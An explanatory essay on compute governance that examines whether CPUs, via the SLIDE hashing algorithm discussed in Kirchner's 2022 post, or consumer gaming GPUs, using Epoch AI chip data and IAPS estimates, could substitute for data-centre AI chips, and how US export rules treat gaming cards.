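# Commodity hardware and compute governance: Kirchner's 2022 post and the chip data of Hobbhahn, Heim and Aydos

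## What compute governance assumes about hardware

Compute governance means using control over computing hardware, or knowledge about it, to steer how people develop and use artificial intelligence. "Compute" is the field's shorthand for computing power. A government practises compute governance when it forbids the export of certain chips or makes companies report their largest training runs.

AI systems need data and algorithms as well as chips, but anyone who has a copy of the data or algorithms can make another for almost nothing. Chips are physical objects that only one company can use at a time, and leading AI systems need a great many of them. In *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence*, Sastry, Heim and colleagues (2024) report that the compute used to train notable AI models grew by a factor of 350 million in thirteen years, doubling about every six months.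 Operations per dollar doubled only every two years or so, so developers got much of the increase by spending more and combining more chips.

The chips in question are specialised and expensive. If a developer could train a powerful model on processors from an ordinary computer shop, rules written for the specialised chips would not cover that developer. This worry goes back at least to 2022 and includes several possibilities that are easy to confuse.

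### Processors and how to measure them

Every computer has a central processing unit (CPU), a general-purpose processor that is good at carrying out varied instructions one after another. A graphics processing unit (GPU) does many simple calculations at once. Engineers designed GPUs to draw images, but training a neural network is mostly the same kind of arithmetic. Sastry and colleagues date the start of the deep learning era to around 2010–2012, when researchers began to train AI systems on GPUs.

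GPUs now come in two broad kinds. A consumer GPU, such as the Nvidia RTX 4090, is a graphics card for a personal computer, and most buyers want it for playing games. A data-centre GPU, such as the Nvidia H100, is built to work in large linked groups. "Commodity hardware" means processors sold for general use, and writers have applied the phrase to both CPUs and consumer GPUs.

Computing work is usually measured in floating-point operations (FLOP), which are single arithmetic operations, such as additions or multiplications, on decimal numbers. A machine's speed is measured in FLOP/s, the number of these operations it performs per second. Epoch AI's *Trends in machine learning hardware* (2023), by Marius Hobbhahn, Lennart Heim and Gökçe Aydos, gives the H100 a peak speed of about 990 trillion FLOP/s on 16-bit numbers, a fairly imprecise format that AI developers often use because it is fast.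 Real training runs reach perhaps 20% to 70% of the peak.

A rough calculation gives a sense of scale. Sastry and colleagues use an estimate of 2 × 10²⁵ FLOP for the training of GPT-4, OpenAI's leading model of 2023, and assume that an H100 runs at 30% of its peak. Then

2 × 10²⁵ FLOP ÷ (0.3 × 9.9 × 10¹⁴ FLOP/s) ≈ 6.7 × 10¹⁰ seconds,

or about 2,100 years on a single chip. Ten thousand chips that shared the work perfectly would need eleven weeks. At the rental price in the same calculation, $5.60 per chip per hour, the bill comes to about $105 million either way.

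### Why training needs linked chips

Time is one reason to use many chips, then. Memory is the other, and it applies even to a developer with unlimited patience.

A neural network is a long list of numbers called parameters, and a chip can work on them quickly only if they are in its own memory. An H100 has 80 gigabytes of memory, which 40 billion 16-bit parameters would fill at two bytes each. Training also needs memory for other data, chiefly the intermediate results (activations) and the calculated direction in which each parameter should change (gradients). Developers could keep the rest in the computer's main memory or on a disk, but both are far slower, so they normally split the model across several chips. The chips must then pass activations and gradients to one another throughout the run.

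That makes training possible, and developers make it fast by copying the whole arrangement. Kryś, Sharma and Egan (2025) describe this method, called data parallelism, in *Distributed and Decentralised Training*. Several copies of the model run side by side, and each updates its own parameters using a different share of the training data. The copies then differ, so they exchange updates to produce one common version before the next round. Without this exchange, the developer would end up with many poorly trained models instead of one good one.

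Both arrangements produce a lot of traffic. Interconnect bandwidth is the amount of data that chips can send to one another per second, and when it is too low, the chips sit idle. Google trained PaLM, a 2022 language model, on 6,144 chips, and later models have needed more. Short, specialised cables carry far more data than long ordinary ones, so developers have traditionally put the chips for a training run in one building. Data-centre GPUs also have an expensive kind of fast memory in the same package as the processor. According to Epoch AI, gaming cards lack this memory because leaving it out saves money.

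Training is done in large data centres that use a lot of power because of how training works, and much of compute governance depends on training continuing to need them.

### Four properties of AI hardware

Sastry and colleagues argue that governing compute is feasible because compute is detectable, excludable and quantifiable, and because its supply chain is concentrated.

Large AI data centers are detectable because their size makes them hard to hide. Amazon's cloud business announced a machine with 20,000 H100s, and Sastry and colleagues calculate from Nvidia's power figures that its chip servers alone would draw more than 25 megawatts. Epoch AI's *AI data centers*, a public database updated in November 2026, uses satellite images and permits to track the construction of such sites. In the images, Epoch AI looks for cooling equipment, backup generators and electrical substations.

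Locating a data centre doesn't establish that anyone is training AI there, since most data centres also host work unrelated to AI. Metering its power may help. Kimpson, Baker and Graham (2026), in *Detecting AI Training in Datacentre Power*, looked for the regular rhythm that synchronised training leaves in a facility's electricity use. On simulated data, their method caught at least 96% of training runs, with a false-alarm rate of 1%, when the operator made no effort to hide them. This is a strong result for a cheap instrument, but someone must already know which building to meter.

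Excludability means that whoever holds a chip can stop others from using it. A cloud company can cut off a customer in moments, and an owner can simply unplug the chip. Algorithms can't be controlled this way. In the 1970s the United States government tried to restrict access to the RSA encryption method and failed. It has had more means of restricting chips, and in October 2022 it barred the sale of the most relevant AI chips to Chinese organisations. Those rules exempted consumer-grade chips because officials wanted to control AI data centres without hindering gamers.

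Compute is quantifiable. A regulator can count chips and look up their speed, and can therefore set a numerical threshold. President Biden's Executive Order 14110 of October 2023 required American companies to report on any model trained with more than 10²⁶ operations. It also required reports on any computing cluster in a single data centre with a capacity above 10²⁰ operations per second and connections faster than 100 gigabits per second. That capacity is roughly equal to 100,000 H100s at their 16-bit peak. The order ended in January 2025, but the European Union's AI Act also sets compute thresholds, as the Leverhulme Centre for the Future of Intelligence's *What role can compute play in AI governance* notes.

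The supply chain for AI chips is unusually concentrated. One company, ASML, makes the extreme ultraviolet lithography machines that print the finest circuits. One of its customers, TSMC, manufactures the large majority of the most advanced AI chips, and Nvidia has more than 90% of the market for data-centre GPU design. A government that wants to change where AI chips go or what features they have therefore needs the cooperation of only a few firms. New competitors cannot appear quickly, because extreme ultraviolet machines took decades and billions of dollars to develop.

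Writers on compute governance now commonly cite these properties. In the United Nations' *Verification of Frontier AI* (2025), scientific advisers gave the first two as reasons to build international verification around hardware.

### The line between AI chips and everything else

Sastry and colleagues estimate that data-centre AI chips made up less than 1% of the high-end chips produced in 2022, and fewer than one in 400,000 of all chips. They regard this as a great advantage because a regulator can monitor a tiny class of industrial equipment and leave people's laptops alone. They recommend that rules exclude consumer hardware as far as possible, to protect privacy and avoid concentrating power over ordinary computing.

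The recommendation makes sense only while the chips that matter for advanced AI stay separate from the chips that people have at home. Sastry and colleagues acknowledge that "no foundational facts rule out" training a model on many linked gaming GPUs, either in a dedicated cluster or spread very widely, although they judged the widely spread version technically infeasible in 2024. They also concede that the performance loss might not discourage a determined actor, in which case governments might have to rely more on other tools.

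Later work makes the same point more strongly. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) calls the assumption that frontier training happens in centralised, identifiable data centres "increasingly fragile". It cites a critic named Mueller, who describes AI compute as "just distributed computing" and argues that governing it would require total control over distributed computing infrastructure, which he considers unrealistic at best. *Decentralised AI Training and Inference with BlockTrain* (2026) lists the properties that make compute a governable bottleneck, then presents training on consumer-compatible hardware as a direct attack on that bottleneck.

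The disagreement with Mueller is about whether a regulator can separate the chips that matter for training from other chips. This is possible if training needs something that only data-centre GPUs provide. But if those GPUs are merely the most convenient option, the separation will work only until someone has a reason to use less convenient chips.

### Two works on ordinary hardware

Two earlier pieces of writing are relevant here, and they cover different hardware. In *Compute governance: the role of commodity hardware*, posted on the discussion site LessWrong on 26 March 2022, Jan Hendrik Kirchner asks whether CPUs could make a comeback and drive the next wave of progress in machine learning. His short answer is that they probably won't. The *Compute governance* topic page on the EA Forum, a site for the effective altruism community, credits Kirchner for its definition of the subject.

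Hobbhahn, Heim and Aydos published their report with Epoch AI, a research group, on 9 November 2023. They ask how quickly the hardware behind machine learning is improving, in speed, memory, interconnect bandwidth, energy use and value for money. To find out they compiled data on 47 chips common in notable AI experiments and set them beside 1,948 other GPUs, mostly of the general kind. This makes their report useful for comparing a gaming card with a data-centre chip, even though governance is not its subject. (Heim is also one of the lead authors of the 2024 paper on the four properties, which cites the Epoch report.)

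Neither work estimates how much computing power pooled consumer GPUs could provide. Kirchner was writing about CPUs, and the Epoch report compares chips one at a time. In July 2025, Kryś and colleagues still listed a precise estimate of this among the things the governance debate needed.

### Three separate questions

The phrase "commodity hardware" runs together three questions, and an answer to one of them settles very little about the others.

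Kirchner asks whether a different kind of processor could replace AI chips. If one could, the supply chain might be less concentrated. Nvidia's hold on data-centre GPUs gives a government leverage only as long as developers need them. If CPUs did the job as well, the leverage would shift to the companies that design CPUs, and a huge number of suitable machines would already be in use or for sale second-hand. However, a CPU cluster large enough to train a leading model would still fill a large building, which satellites could find.

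If consumer GPUs bought in bulk could replace data-centre GPUs, excludability would be at risk. Shops sell graphics cards to anyone, and a buyer who spreads orders over many shops looks much like a crowd of gamers. The American exceptions for consumer chips assumed that such a buyer would gain little by doing this. The supply chain would stay largely the same, because Nvidia designs the leading cards of both kinds. A warehouse full of gaming cards would still need plenty of power and cooling.

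In decentralised training, many independent owners contribute hardware, which they could pool over the internet. This threatens detectability most, because there might be no warehouse to find, and a gaming computer in a bedroom has no substation and nobody will put a meter on it. Kryś and colleagues distinguish this from distributed training, in which one organisation runs a single job across several distant sites, as OpenAI did for GPT-4.5. Distributed training makes each site smaller, but the sites can still be data centres full of specialised chips with a known owner.

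Quantifiability applies to commodity hardware better than the other three properties do, because a FLOP is the same on any chip. But a regulator can use a total only if someone is able to add it up, and a legal definition can miss hardware even when its total capacity can be calculated. The cluster rule in Executive Order 14110 would have covered a large enough warehouse of gaming cards if its owner had installed fast networking. An internet pool of the same total capacity would have failed both the networking and the location requirements, because its members have slow connections and do not share a building.

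## Could CPUs replace AI chips? Kirchner's argument

Kirchner questions an assumption he found in policy proposals at the time, that research on advanced AI needs the latest specialised chips. The assumption had good grounds, since by his figures these chips are up to a thousand times more efficient than CPUs, a lead equal to about twenty years of ordinary CPU progress. But he asks whether leading researchers need them or may use them only because they are convenient. He had a particular reason to ask in 2022, because a group at Rice University in Texas had reported training neural networks faster on CPUs than on a data-centre GPU.

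### How SLIDE skips most of the work

A neural network consists of layers of units. Each unit multiplies the numbers from the previous layer by its own weights, which are the network's parameters, and adds up the products. A simple adjustment to this sum gives the unit's activation. GPUs are fast at this because they compute a whole layer as one large matrix multiplication. For any one input, though, most units in a large network have activations at or near zero and barely affect the answer, so much of that work may be wasted.

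It is hard to know which units to skip without computing them all first. Chen, Medini and colleagues (2019), in *SLIDE*, used locality-sensitive hashing to do this. A hash function turns a list of numbers into a short code, and a locality-sensitive one tends to give similar lists the same code. A unit's activation is high when its weights resemble the input, so a match between their codes is a quick sign that the unit is worth computing.

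In one simple version, each digit of the code records on which side of a random plane the list falls, if one pictures the list as an arrow in space. G-Research's *Implementing SLIDE* (2022) explains why this works: a random plane rarely separates two arrows that point in nearly the same direction. Two arrows at an angle θ fall on the same side with probability p = 1 − θ/180°. SLIDE joins K digits into each code and keeps L separate tables of codes, so a unit matches the input in at least one table with probability

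1 − (1 − p^K)^L.

In one test, Chen and colleagues used 9 digits and 50 tables. With these settings, a unit at 45° to the input has a 98% chance of matching it in at least one table, while a unit at right angles has a 9% chance. SLIDE searches the tables in random order and stops when it has enough units.

Before training starts, SLIDE stores every unit in the hash tables under the hash codes of its weights. For each training example, it hashes the layer's input, looks up the matching units, computes their activations and treats all the others as zero. It updates only the weights it has used. These updates gradually make the codes out of date, so SLIDE refiles the units, first after 50 rounds and then at growing intervals. Different examples mostly use different units, so many CPU cores can work in parallel without waiting for one another.

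Computing a layer of 100,000 units, each of which receives 128 numbers, takes 100,000 × 128 = 12.8 million multiplications per example. If SLIDE selects 0.5% of the units, it computes 500 of them with 64,000 multiplications, or 200 times fewer. The correction step shrinks by the same factor. Most of this saving remains after the lookup, which uses 50 tables of 9-digit codes and so requires 450 digits. Each digit takes about 43 additions, because the planes can leave out two thirds of the numbers, which makes about 19,000 additions in total.

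### The race against a GPU

The main test used Amazon-670K, a shopping dataset. Given one product, the network had to predict which of 670,091 products the customer might also want, and its output layer had one unit for each product. More than 99% of the computation was in this layer, the only one in which Chen and colleagues used hashing. SLIDE computed about 3,000 of the layer's units per example.

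SLIDE on 44 CPU cores reached any given level of accuracy 2.7 times faster than TensorFlow, Google's machine learning software, on an Nvidia V100 data-centre GPU. Better use of the CPU's memory raised this to 3.5 times. On a smaller dataset, Delicious-200K, SLIDE without this change was 1.8 times faster than the GPU. SLIDE skipped the arithmetic for more than 99.5% of the output layer but ran only about ten times faster than TensorFlow on the same CPU, partly because fetching scattered data from memory is slow.

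Two years later the Rice group and researchers from Intel rewrote the software for newer CPUs. Kirchner reports a speedup of up to 7 times and presents it as an improvement on the earlier 3.5, but the two numbers have different baselines. The sevenfold gain in *Accelerating SLIDE Deep Learning on Modern CPUs* (Daghaghi, Meisburger and colleagues, 2021) is over the older SLIDE on the same CPU. Compared with a V100, the new version on a 112-core server was 7.8 times faster on Amazon-670K, and 4.2 and 15.5 times faster on two other datasets.

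Those are larger margins than the one Kirchner quotes, but the same experiments make the original result look weaker. Daghaghi and colleagues trained on larger batches of examples, which gave better accuracy, and with these batches the older SLIDE roughly tied with the V100 on Amazon-670K. Ordinary TensorFlow, without hashing, was only 1% slower on the 112-core server than on the GPU. A GPU normally wins easily when both processors run the same software, so a tie means the task makes little use of what GPUs are good at.

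Kirchner also points out in a footnote that the 2019 test compared a top-of-the-range CPU machine with a mid-range GPU machine, and he was surprised to find that the CPU option was no cheaper.

The Rice group also hadn't tried the algorithm on a GPU. Pan, Zhang and colleagues did so in *G-SLIDE*, using an RTX 2080 Ti, a gaming card. It completed each pass through Amazon-670K 11.9 times faster than SLIDE did on a 32-core server CPU, and each pass through a Wikipedia dataset 20.8 times faster. Its accuracy settled at about 90% of TensorFlow's. Even so, this is the most damaging result for the idea of a CPU comeback, because SLIDE's speed came from skipping work, and GPUs can do that too.

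### What would follow if CPUs won

Kirchner takes the published results at face value and considers what they would mean for governance. Leverage would shift towards Intel. Intel and AMD dominate the design of leading CPUs, and Intel was also one of three companies still running state-of-the-art chip factories. If governments cut buyers off from AI chips, those buyers could turn to the second-hand market for CPUs, which is much larger than the one for AI chips.

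Existing supercomputers would also become useful for AI. Kirchner calculates that Fugaku, a Japanese supercomputer built from CPUs, could repeat the training of AlphaGo Zero, DeepMind's 2017 Go-playing program, in under a week. His estimate assumes that the software would carry over, which he calls a strong assumption. It was stronger than he suggests, because AlphaGo Zero relied on convolutional layers, which Chen and colleagues had not yet added to SLIDE.

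His boldest claim concerns AI timelines, meaning forecasts of when AI will match or surpass people. A sevenfold speedup, he writes, would shorten them by at least six to seven years. He cites a 2020 forecast by the researcher Ajeya Cotra but doesn't show the calculation. It probably runs as follows:

log₂ 7 ≈ 2.8 doublings, and 2.8 × 2.1 to 2.5 years ≈ 6 to 7 years.

This is how long hardware's value for money would take to rise sevenfold if it doubled every 2.1 to 2.5 years. It is a reasonable measure of hardware progress, but timelines also depend on how much developers spend and how fast algorithms improve. Sastry and colleagues give a six-month doubling time for training compute. At that rate, a sevenfold gain takes 2.8 doublings, so it amounts to a head start of about 17 months. Progress in algorithms would shorten the head start further.

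The sevenfold input is also doubtful. It is the gain over older CPU software, measured in training hours rather than dollars. If the CPU machine costs more than the GPU machine, a developer with a fixed budget gets less than the full speedup. A one-off gain for a single type of network doesn't justify moving a general AI forecast by years.

### Kirchner's doubts, and what happened next

Kirchner gave three reasons for thinking that CPUs probably wouldn't take over, and later evidence supports all of them.

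He began by arguing that SLIDE, if it worked in general, could make both AI chips and the standard way of training networks obsolete, and that changes that large are rare. Researchers also mostly hadn't adopted it after three years, while the transformer, the design behind today's language models, had spread through almost every area of AI in about the same time.

Two days before Kirchner's post appeared, G-Research, a quantitative finance firm, published its attempt to rebuild SLIDE in another programming language. Its version beat a GPU on Delicious-200K, but a single answer was correct for almost 40% of that dataset's test cases, so even a simple model might have done well. On Amazon-670K, the engineers couldn't match the original accuracy, and an ordinary network on a GPU learned fastest.

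Kirchner also doubted that the method would transfer to other networks. It requires choosing a hash function that suits the data, and the network must be sparse, with only a few units active for each input. Some designs are much less sparse than others. Which layers are sparse also matters. The networks in SLIDE's tests did nearly all their computation in one enormous output layer, which is unusual. GPT-3, OpenAI's 2020 language model, chooses among roughly 50,000 word fragments, and its output layer holds only about 0.4% of its 175 billion parameters, so hashing that layer alone would save almost no computation.

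Kirchner was still unsure whether the method would scale from one machine to thousands. Yan, Medini and colleagues (2022) had already spread it over several CPU machines in *Distributed SLIDE*. Two of these machines trained a model on Amazon-670K about as fast as one A100, the V100's successor. They needed far less communication than with standard software because each machine sent only the activations it had computed.

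However, adding machines soon stopped helping. With 16 cores per machine and a slow network, one pass through the data took 6,706 seconds on one machine, 3,260 on four and 3,840 on eight. With only 4 cores per machine, eight machines were still about three times faster than one, far short of the eightfold speedup that perfect sharing would give. Yan and colleagues attribute part of the problem to communication software that could not run in parallel, which better engineering might fix. But these networks had fewer than a billion parameters, and leading developers need thousands of chips to work together.

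Anshumali Shrivastava, the Rice professor behind the project, founded ThirdAI in April 2021 with his former student Tharun Medini to turn the idea into a business, and soon raised $6 million, according to InnovationMap, a Houston news site. The company built a training system for CPUs called BOLT, which computes only a small fraction of the activations for each input, as its staff describe in Anyscale's *How ThirdAI uses Ray for parallel training of billion parameter neural networks*. In September 2023 ThirdAI (2023) announced BOLT2.5B, which it called the first generative language model trained only on CPUs. The model extended the method beyond shopping recommendations, but it was one-seventieth the size of GPT-3, which was then three years old. The leading developers went on training with GPUs and similar chips.

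### Sparsity without CPUs

Sparsity caught on in a form that suits GPUs. A mixture-of-experts model divides some of its layers into blocks called experts, and a small router picks a few of them for each piece of text. Like SLIDE, the model skips most of its parameters. But SLIDE picks out single units scattered through memory, while each expert is a large block that a GPU can compute with ordinary matrix multiplication. DeepSeek-V3, a Chinese model released in December 2024, has 671 billion parameters and uses about 37 billion of them at a time. DeepSeek trained it on 2,048 Nvidia H800 data-centre GPUs.

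CPUs benefit more when running a finished model, which takes far less computation than training one. *CPU-Only Inference Models*, a set of measurements on the model-sharing site Hugging Face, includes a 20-billion-parameter model that uses 8 of its 256 experts at a time. It produced about 28 tokens (word fragments) per second on a four-core laptop processor from around 2019. Low precision also helps. Microsoft's *BitNet b1.58 2B4T* describes models whose weights take only three values, and reports that a 100-billion-parameter version can write 5 to 7 tokens per second on ordinary CPUs. Controls on AI chips may therefore do little to stop people from using a model they already have. But Kirchner asked whether CPUs could drive the next advances, which still depend on training.

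Readers of his post had largely anticipated this outcome. One commenter objected that a 44-core Intel processor is very expensive, that recommendation models are a niche, and that their sparse data should be close to the worst case for a GPU. The largest recommendation systems relied on specialised hardware anyway. Kirchner agreed and replied that SLIDE was "probably a dud".

Another commenter noted that the Rice group had compared a sparse algorithm on a general-purpose chip with a dense algorithm on a chip built for dense work. Nobody had tested a sparse algorithm on a chip built for sparse work, which he expected to be the fastest. Someone replied that some cryptocurrencies use calculations designed to give custom chips little advantage, and that the best custom chips for these were only about three times better than ordinary processors, despite huge financial incentives. The commenter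 accepted the example but doubted that it applied to AI, where the important algorithms will probably involve a lot of parallel work.

Kirchner concluded that a developer would build advanced AI on commodity hardware only if it both could and had to. He suggested that a treaty restricting custom chips might force it to. This complicates compute governance, because effective controls would give some developers a reason to use CPUs. The cost would still deter most developers. At a hundredfold disadvantage, well below the thousandfold ceiling he mentions, the GPT-4-scale training run priced earlier at $105 million would cost more than $10 billion.

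## Could consumer GPUs replace data-centre GPUs?

Replacing AI chips with CPUs would be very expensive for a developer. Gaming cards are a more serious substitute because they do the same kind of arithmetic as data-centre GPUs, often for less money. But data-centre GPUs also provide other capabilities, so cheaper arithmetic may not be enough for gaming cards to replace them.

### How quickly the chips have improved

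Epoch AI's 2023 report covers 47 machine learning chips released from 2010 to 2023 and 1,948 general GPUs released from 2006 to 2021. Its figures are peak values from manufacturers' specification sheets. At 32-bit precision, speed doubled every 2.3 years in both groups, although the machine learning chips were consistently among the fastest on sale. Operations per dollar doubled every 2.1 years for machine learning GPUs and every 2.5 years for general ones. Memory improved more slowly. On machine learning chips, its size and the rate at which the chip can read it each doubled about every four years.

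Over ten years at those rates, speed grows about twentyfold and memory less than sixfold. Engineers call this gap the memory wall. Models too large for one chip's memory have to be spread over several, so the links between chips also matter more.

These trends don't show whether gaming cards are catching up, because the two groups don't separate consumer GPUs from data-centre GPUs. For example, the machine learning group's best value at 32-bit precision is the Radeon RX 7900 XTX, an AMD gaming card.

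### Why the best buy depends on the number format

To compare value for money, Epoch AI took each chip's release price, adjusted it for inflation and spread it over two years of use. For chips that companies only rent out, it worked back from Google's cloud prices. The RX 7900 XTX delivered about 4.2 × 10¹⁸ operations per dollar, and machine learning GPUs as a group looked like poor value.

Data-centre GPUs looked poor partly because 32-bit arithmetic is a bad test of them. An H100 performs about 990 trillion operations per second on 16-bit numbers but about 66 trillion on 32-bit ones. The RX 7900 XTX, which went on sale for about $1,000, performs about 61 trillion on 32-bit numbers. The H100 is faster on 16-bit numbers because they take up less room on the chip and in memory, and because it has tensor cores, which are circuits built to multiply whole blocks of numbers. A 32-bit comparison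 reflects little of either advantage.

Nvidia's gaming cards also have tensor cores. At 32 bits, the Radeon delivers more operations per dollar than the RTX 4090, but on 4-bit integers the RTX 4090 delivers about ten times as many as the Radeon. Although Epoch AI describes such formats as common in training, developers use 4-bit integers mainly to run finished models, so the tenfold lead is better evidence of the card's value for running models than for training them.

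A gaming card can still offer more operations per dollar than a data-centre GPU, but that measure leaves out memory and interconnect bandwidth. Epoch AI therefore judges a typical gaming card "much less appropriate for ML training".

### Forty-seven cards or fourteen

A common way of training a model takes 16 bytes of memory per parameter. The parameter itself takes two bytes as a 16-bit number, and its gradient takes another two. The other twelve hold a more precise copy of the parameter and two running averages, which the training software uses to decide how far to change it. A model with 70 billion parameters then needs

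70 × 10⁹ × 16 bytes = 1.12 × 10¹² bytes, or 1.12 terabytes,

before counting activations. That would fill 47 RTX 4090s, which have 24 gigabytes each, or 14 H100s with 80 gigabytes each.

Anyone can buy 47 gaming cards, but a model split across them has to exchange data over slower links. An H100 exchanges data with other GPUs at up to 900 gigabytes per second through NVLink, Nvidia's own connection. PCIe 5.0, the standard connection inside a computer, reaches 128 gigabytes per second, and the RTX 4090 uses an older version that is half as fast. The 16-bit gradients of a 70-billion-parameter model come to 140 gigabytes. Moving that much data through one chip's links takes about 0.16 seconds over NVLink and 1.1 seconds over PCIe 5.0. Training software divides this traffic among the chips and moves some of it while they calculate, but it has to repeat the exchange throughout the run.

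The H100's advantage in communication speed is greatest within a single server, where eight H100s can communicate at the full NVLink rate. The gap is smaller between servers on an ordinary network, because that traffic passes through PCIe for both kinds of GPU.

Since 2023, the memory gap between consumer and data-centre GPUs has widened, while the gap in link speed has stayed about the same. Nvidia's B200, a successor to the H100, has 180 gigabytes of memory and an NVLink rate of 1,800 gigabytes per second. The RTX 5090, the gaming card of the same generation, has 32 gigabytes and uses PCIe 5.0. The same 70-billion-parameter model would fill 35 RTX 5090s or seven B200s, which is five gaming cards for every data-centre GPU, up from a little over three. Link speeds doubled for both kinds of GPU, so the B200's links are about 14 times faster than the RTX 5090's, the same ratio as between the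 H100 and the RTX 4090.

Specification sheets don't show how much slower a large cluster of gaming cards would be in practice. Epoch AI compared peak figures. It had data on 16-bit tensor-core speed, the kind that matters most in training, for only eight chips, which was too few to give a growth rate. It also drew no conclusions about policy.

### The case that gaming cards are good enough

The strongest evidence on the other side is in *Are Consumer GPUs a Problem for US Export Controls?*, which the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy (IAPS), a think tank, lists under its researcher Erich Grunewald. It predates the release of GPT-5. IAPS reviewed the technical literature, interviewed experts in distributed computing and simulated Chinese efforts to stockpile high-end gaming cards up to 2035.

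IAPS found that such a card costs less than a tenth as much as a data-centre GPU and offers about three to six times more theoretical performance per dollar. At that price, the 47 cards in the memory example cost less than five data-centre GPUs, while the alternative was to buy 14. Even memory is therefore cheaper to buy as gaming cards.

Gaming cards' advantage per dollar is smaller in real training, but it remains. IAPS estimated that data-centre GPUs would train large models about three times faster than gaming cards in 2025 and five times faster in 2035. At a third of the speed and a tenth of the price, gaming cards provide more than three times as much training per dollar. If prices kept the same ratio, they would still provide twice as much in 2035. These comparisons include only the price of the cards. Three RTX 4090s, at 450 watts each, draw nearly twice as much power as one 700-watt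 H100, and they need more servers and network equipment.

Epoch AI stresses the slow links between gaming cards, whereas IAPS expects that, after a substantial engineering effort, the remaining penalty for using these cards would come mainly from slower arithmetic and memory. A developer can make up for slow chips by buying more, but adding chips makes slow links a bigger problem. The threefold estimate is therefore most believable for clusters of moderate size. It rests on simulations and expert judgement, and a training run on tens of thousands of gaming cards would test it much better.

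Engineers could probably overcome some other obstacles. Gaming cards are the wrong shape for many servers, and their driver software isn't built for large AI jobs. Nvidia's licence for that software also forbids using the cards in data centres, which matters to a company that wants support and warranties. IAPS cites news reports that Chinese workshops were already rebuilding gaming cards to fit servers and giving them better memory. With memory doubled to 48 gigabytes per card, the 70-billion-parameter model would need 24 cards instead of 47.

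IAPS estimated that a well-funded effort could stockpile hundreds of thousands or even millions of cards over ten years. Better policy and enforcement could cut the total to about a third. The largest of its three scenarios assumes huge spending and continued access to the market, and IAPS calls it implausible because the United States would probably respond.

Even the lower numbers are large enough to matter. By the earlier calculation, 10,000 H100s could repeat GPT-4's training in eleven weeks. At a third of an H100's speed, 30,000 gaming cards would take just as long, and 300,000 would take about eight days if they shared the work perfectly. IAPS likewise concluded that a stockpile could quickly reproduce GPT-4 and, within five years, supply as much computing power as IAPS expected GPT-5 to use. It did not think this would keep China level with the leading developers. The stockpile would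 probably supply at most a fifth as much computing power as China's own AI chips.

*International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (2025) accepts that gaming cards are arguably more cost-effective, but concludes that an international agreement on AI chips could probably exempt them. Intelligence agencies and data-centre inspectors would soon notice a state or large company using them at scale, especially if it bought a large share of the supply. Restrictions would also do little about the cards people already own. This is a good argument for a treaty with inspections, but a weaker one for export controls, because the United States can't inspect Chinese data centres and can only monitor the chips entering China.

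### Running a finished model

IAPS's estimates are for training. Gaming cards are much better suited to running a finished model, which needs little of the extra memory that training requires and almost none of the heavy data traffic between cards.

A model takes less memory to use than to train, because using it requires no gradients or running averages. A 70-billion-parameter model that needed 47 RTX 4090s for training fits on six once trained, since it takes 140 gigabytes at two bytes per parameter. Compressed to four bits per parameter, with some loss of accuracy, it takes 35 gigabytes and fits on two, leaving some room for working data.

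If each of the two cards holds half the layers, the first only has to pass its final activations to the second. In a typical model of this size, that is 8,192 numbers per token, or about 16 kilobytes, which even a slow link can carry easily. Separate copies of the model that serve different users don't need to exchange anything.

Speed then depends mostly on how fast the cards can read their memory, because they must read all 35 gigabytes of parameters to produce each token for a single user. An RTX 4090 reads about one terabyte per second, so the pair can produce at most about 29 tokens per second when the cards take turns. An H100 reads 3.3 terabytes per second and could produce about 94. At IAPS's prices, the two gaming cards provide nearly a third of the speed for less than a fifth of the price. A company with many users would get more from the H100, because the chip could answer many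 requests each time it read the parameters, and its larger memory would have room for their data.

Bigger models are harder to fit in the memory of consumer GPUs. DeepSeek-V3's 671 billion parameters take about 336 gigabytes at four bits each, which would fill 14 RTX 4090s and leave no room for working data. A machine that size would be awkward to keep at home, but a small company could easily build one. As with CPUs, controls on AI chips would do little to prevent that. They can still limit how many copies a group runs at once, because running thousands of AI agents takes a lot of hardware of any kind.

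### Gaming cards in US export rules

The first American controls on AI chips, in October 2022, applied only to chips that had both high processing speed and fast links to other chips. Nvidia responded by selling China data-centre GPUs with slower links, including the H800s that DeepSeek used to train V3. In 2023 the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), which runs the controls, stopped using link speed (interconnect bandwidth) to decide which chips to restrict (BIS, *Commerce Strengthens Restrictions on Advanced Computing Semiconductors*, 2023).

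The change closed a loophole, but it would also have covered the fastest gaming cards, which had been outside the rules because their links were slow. BIS therefore exempted consumer chips but required exporters to notify it about a small number of high-end gaming chips.

The dividing line uses total processing performance (TPP), which is a chip's peak speed in trillions of operations per second multiplied by the length of the numbers in bits. For 16-bit numbers, an H100 scores about 990 × 16 = 15,840 and an RTX 4090 about 330 × 16 = 5,280. According to Mondaq, the main category of controlled AI chips excludes chips that score below 4,800 and were neither designed nor marketed for data centres, though other rules may still apply to them. Data-centre chips can fall into the category with scores as low as 1,600, depending on their performance per unit of chip area.

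Gaming cards that score 4,800 or more are in the controlled category, but exporters can send them to China under a standing permission. BIS's *Notified Advanced Computing (NAC) and Advanced Computing Authorized (ACA)* describes the procedure as of November 2024. The exporter needs a purchase order and must notify BIS at least 25 days before the first shipment, with documents that show how the maker designed and marketed the chip. BIS then either confirms the permission or requires a licence. Later shipments of the same product to the same buyer need no new notice until they exceed the quantity or value in the first notice. Soon after the system began, McClafferty and Mince (2024) warned exporters in *BIS Clarifies Notification and Licensing Requirements* that approval isn't automatic.

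This system depends heavily on the seller's intent, which is a weak guide to what a buyer will do. IAPS still recommended keeping the distinction for now, because chip designers can work around a purely technical definition, as Nvidia had done with interconnect bandwidth. It wanted BIS to track where gaming cards go, and to refuse the permission to blacklisted companies and their close partners and for any future card well suited to large AI jobs. It also asked manufacturers to void the warranties of gaming cards used in data centres and to make the two kinds of GPU more different. These measures are sensible against bulk buying but would do little about cards already in China.

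The Biden administration's AI Diffusion Rule of January 2025 would have introduced licensing for AI chips worldwide. The Semiconductor Industry Association complained that the rule covered consumer products as well as data-centre ones (SIA, 2025). BIS never enforced it.

Chinese buyers may now also be able to get better chips under licence. In January, BIS (2026) began to review licence applications for China case by case if the chips score below 21,000 and have less than 6,500 gigabytes per second of memory bandwidth. The H100 is below both limits. Each licence BIS grants for these chips gives Chinese buyers less reason to train on gaming cards.

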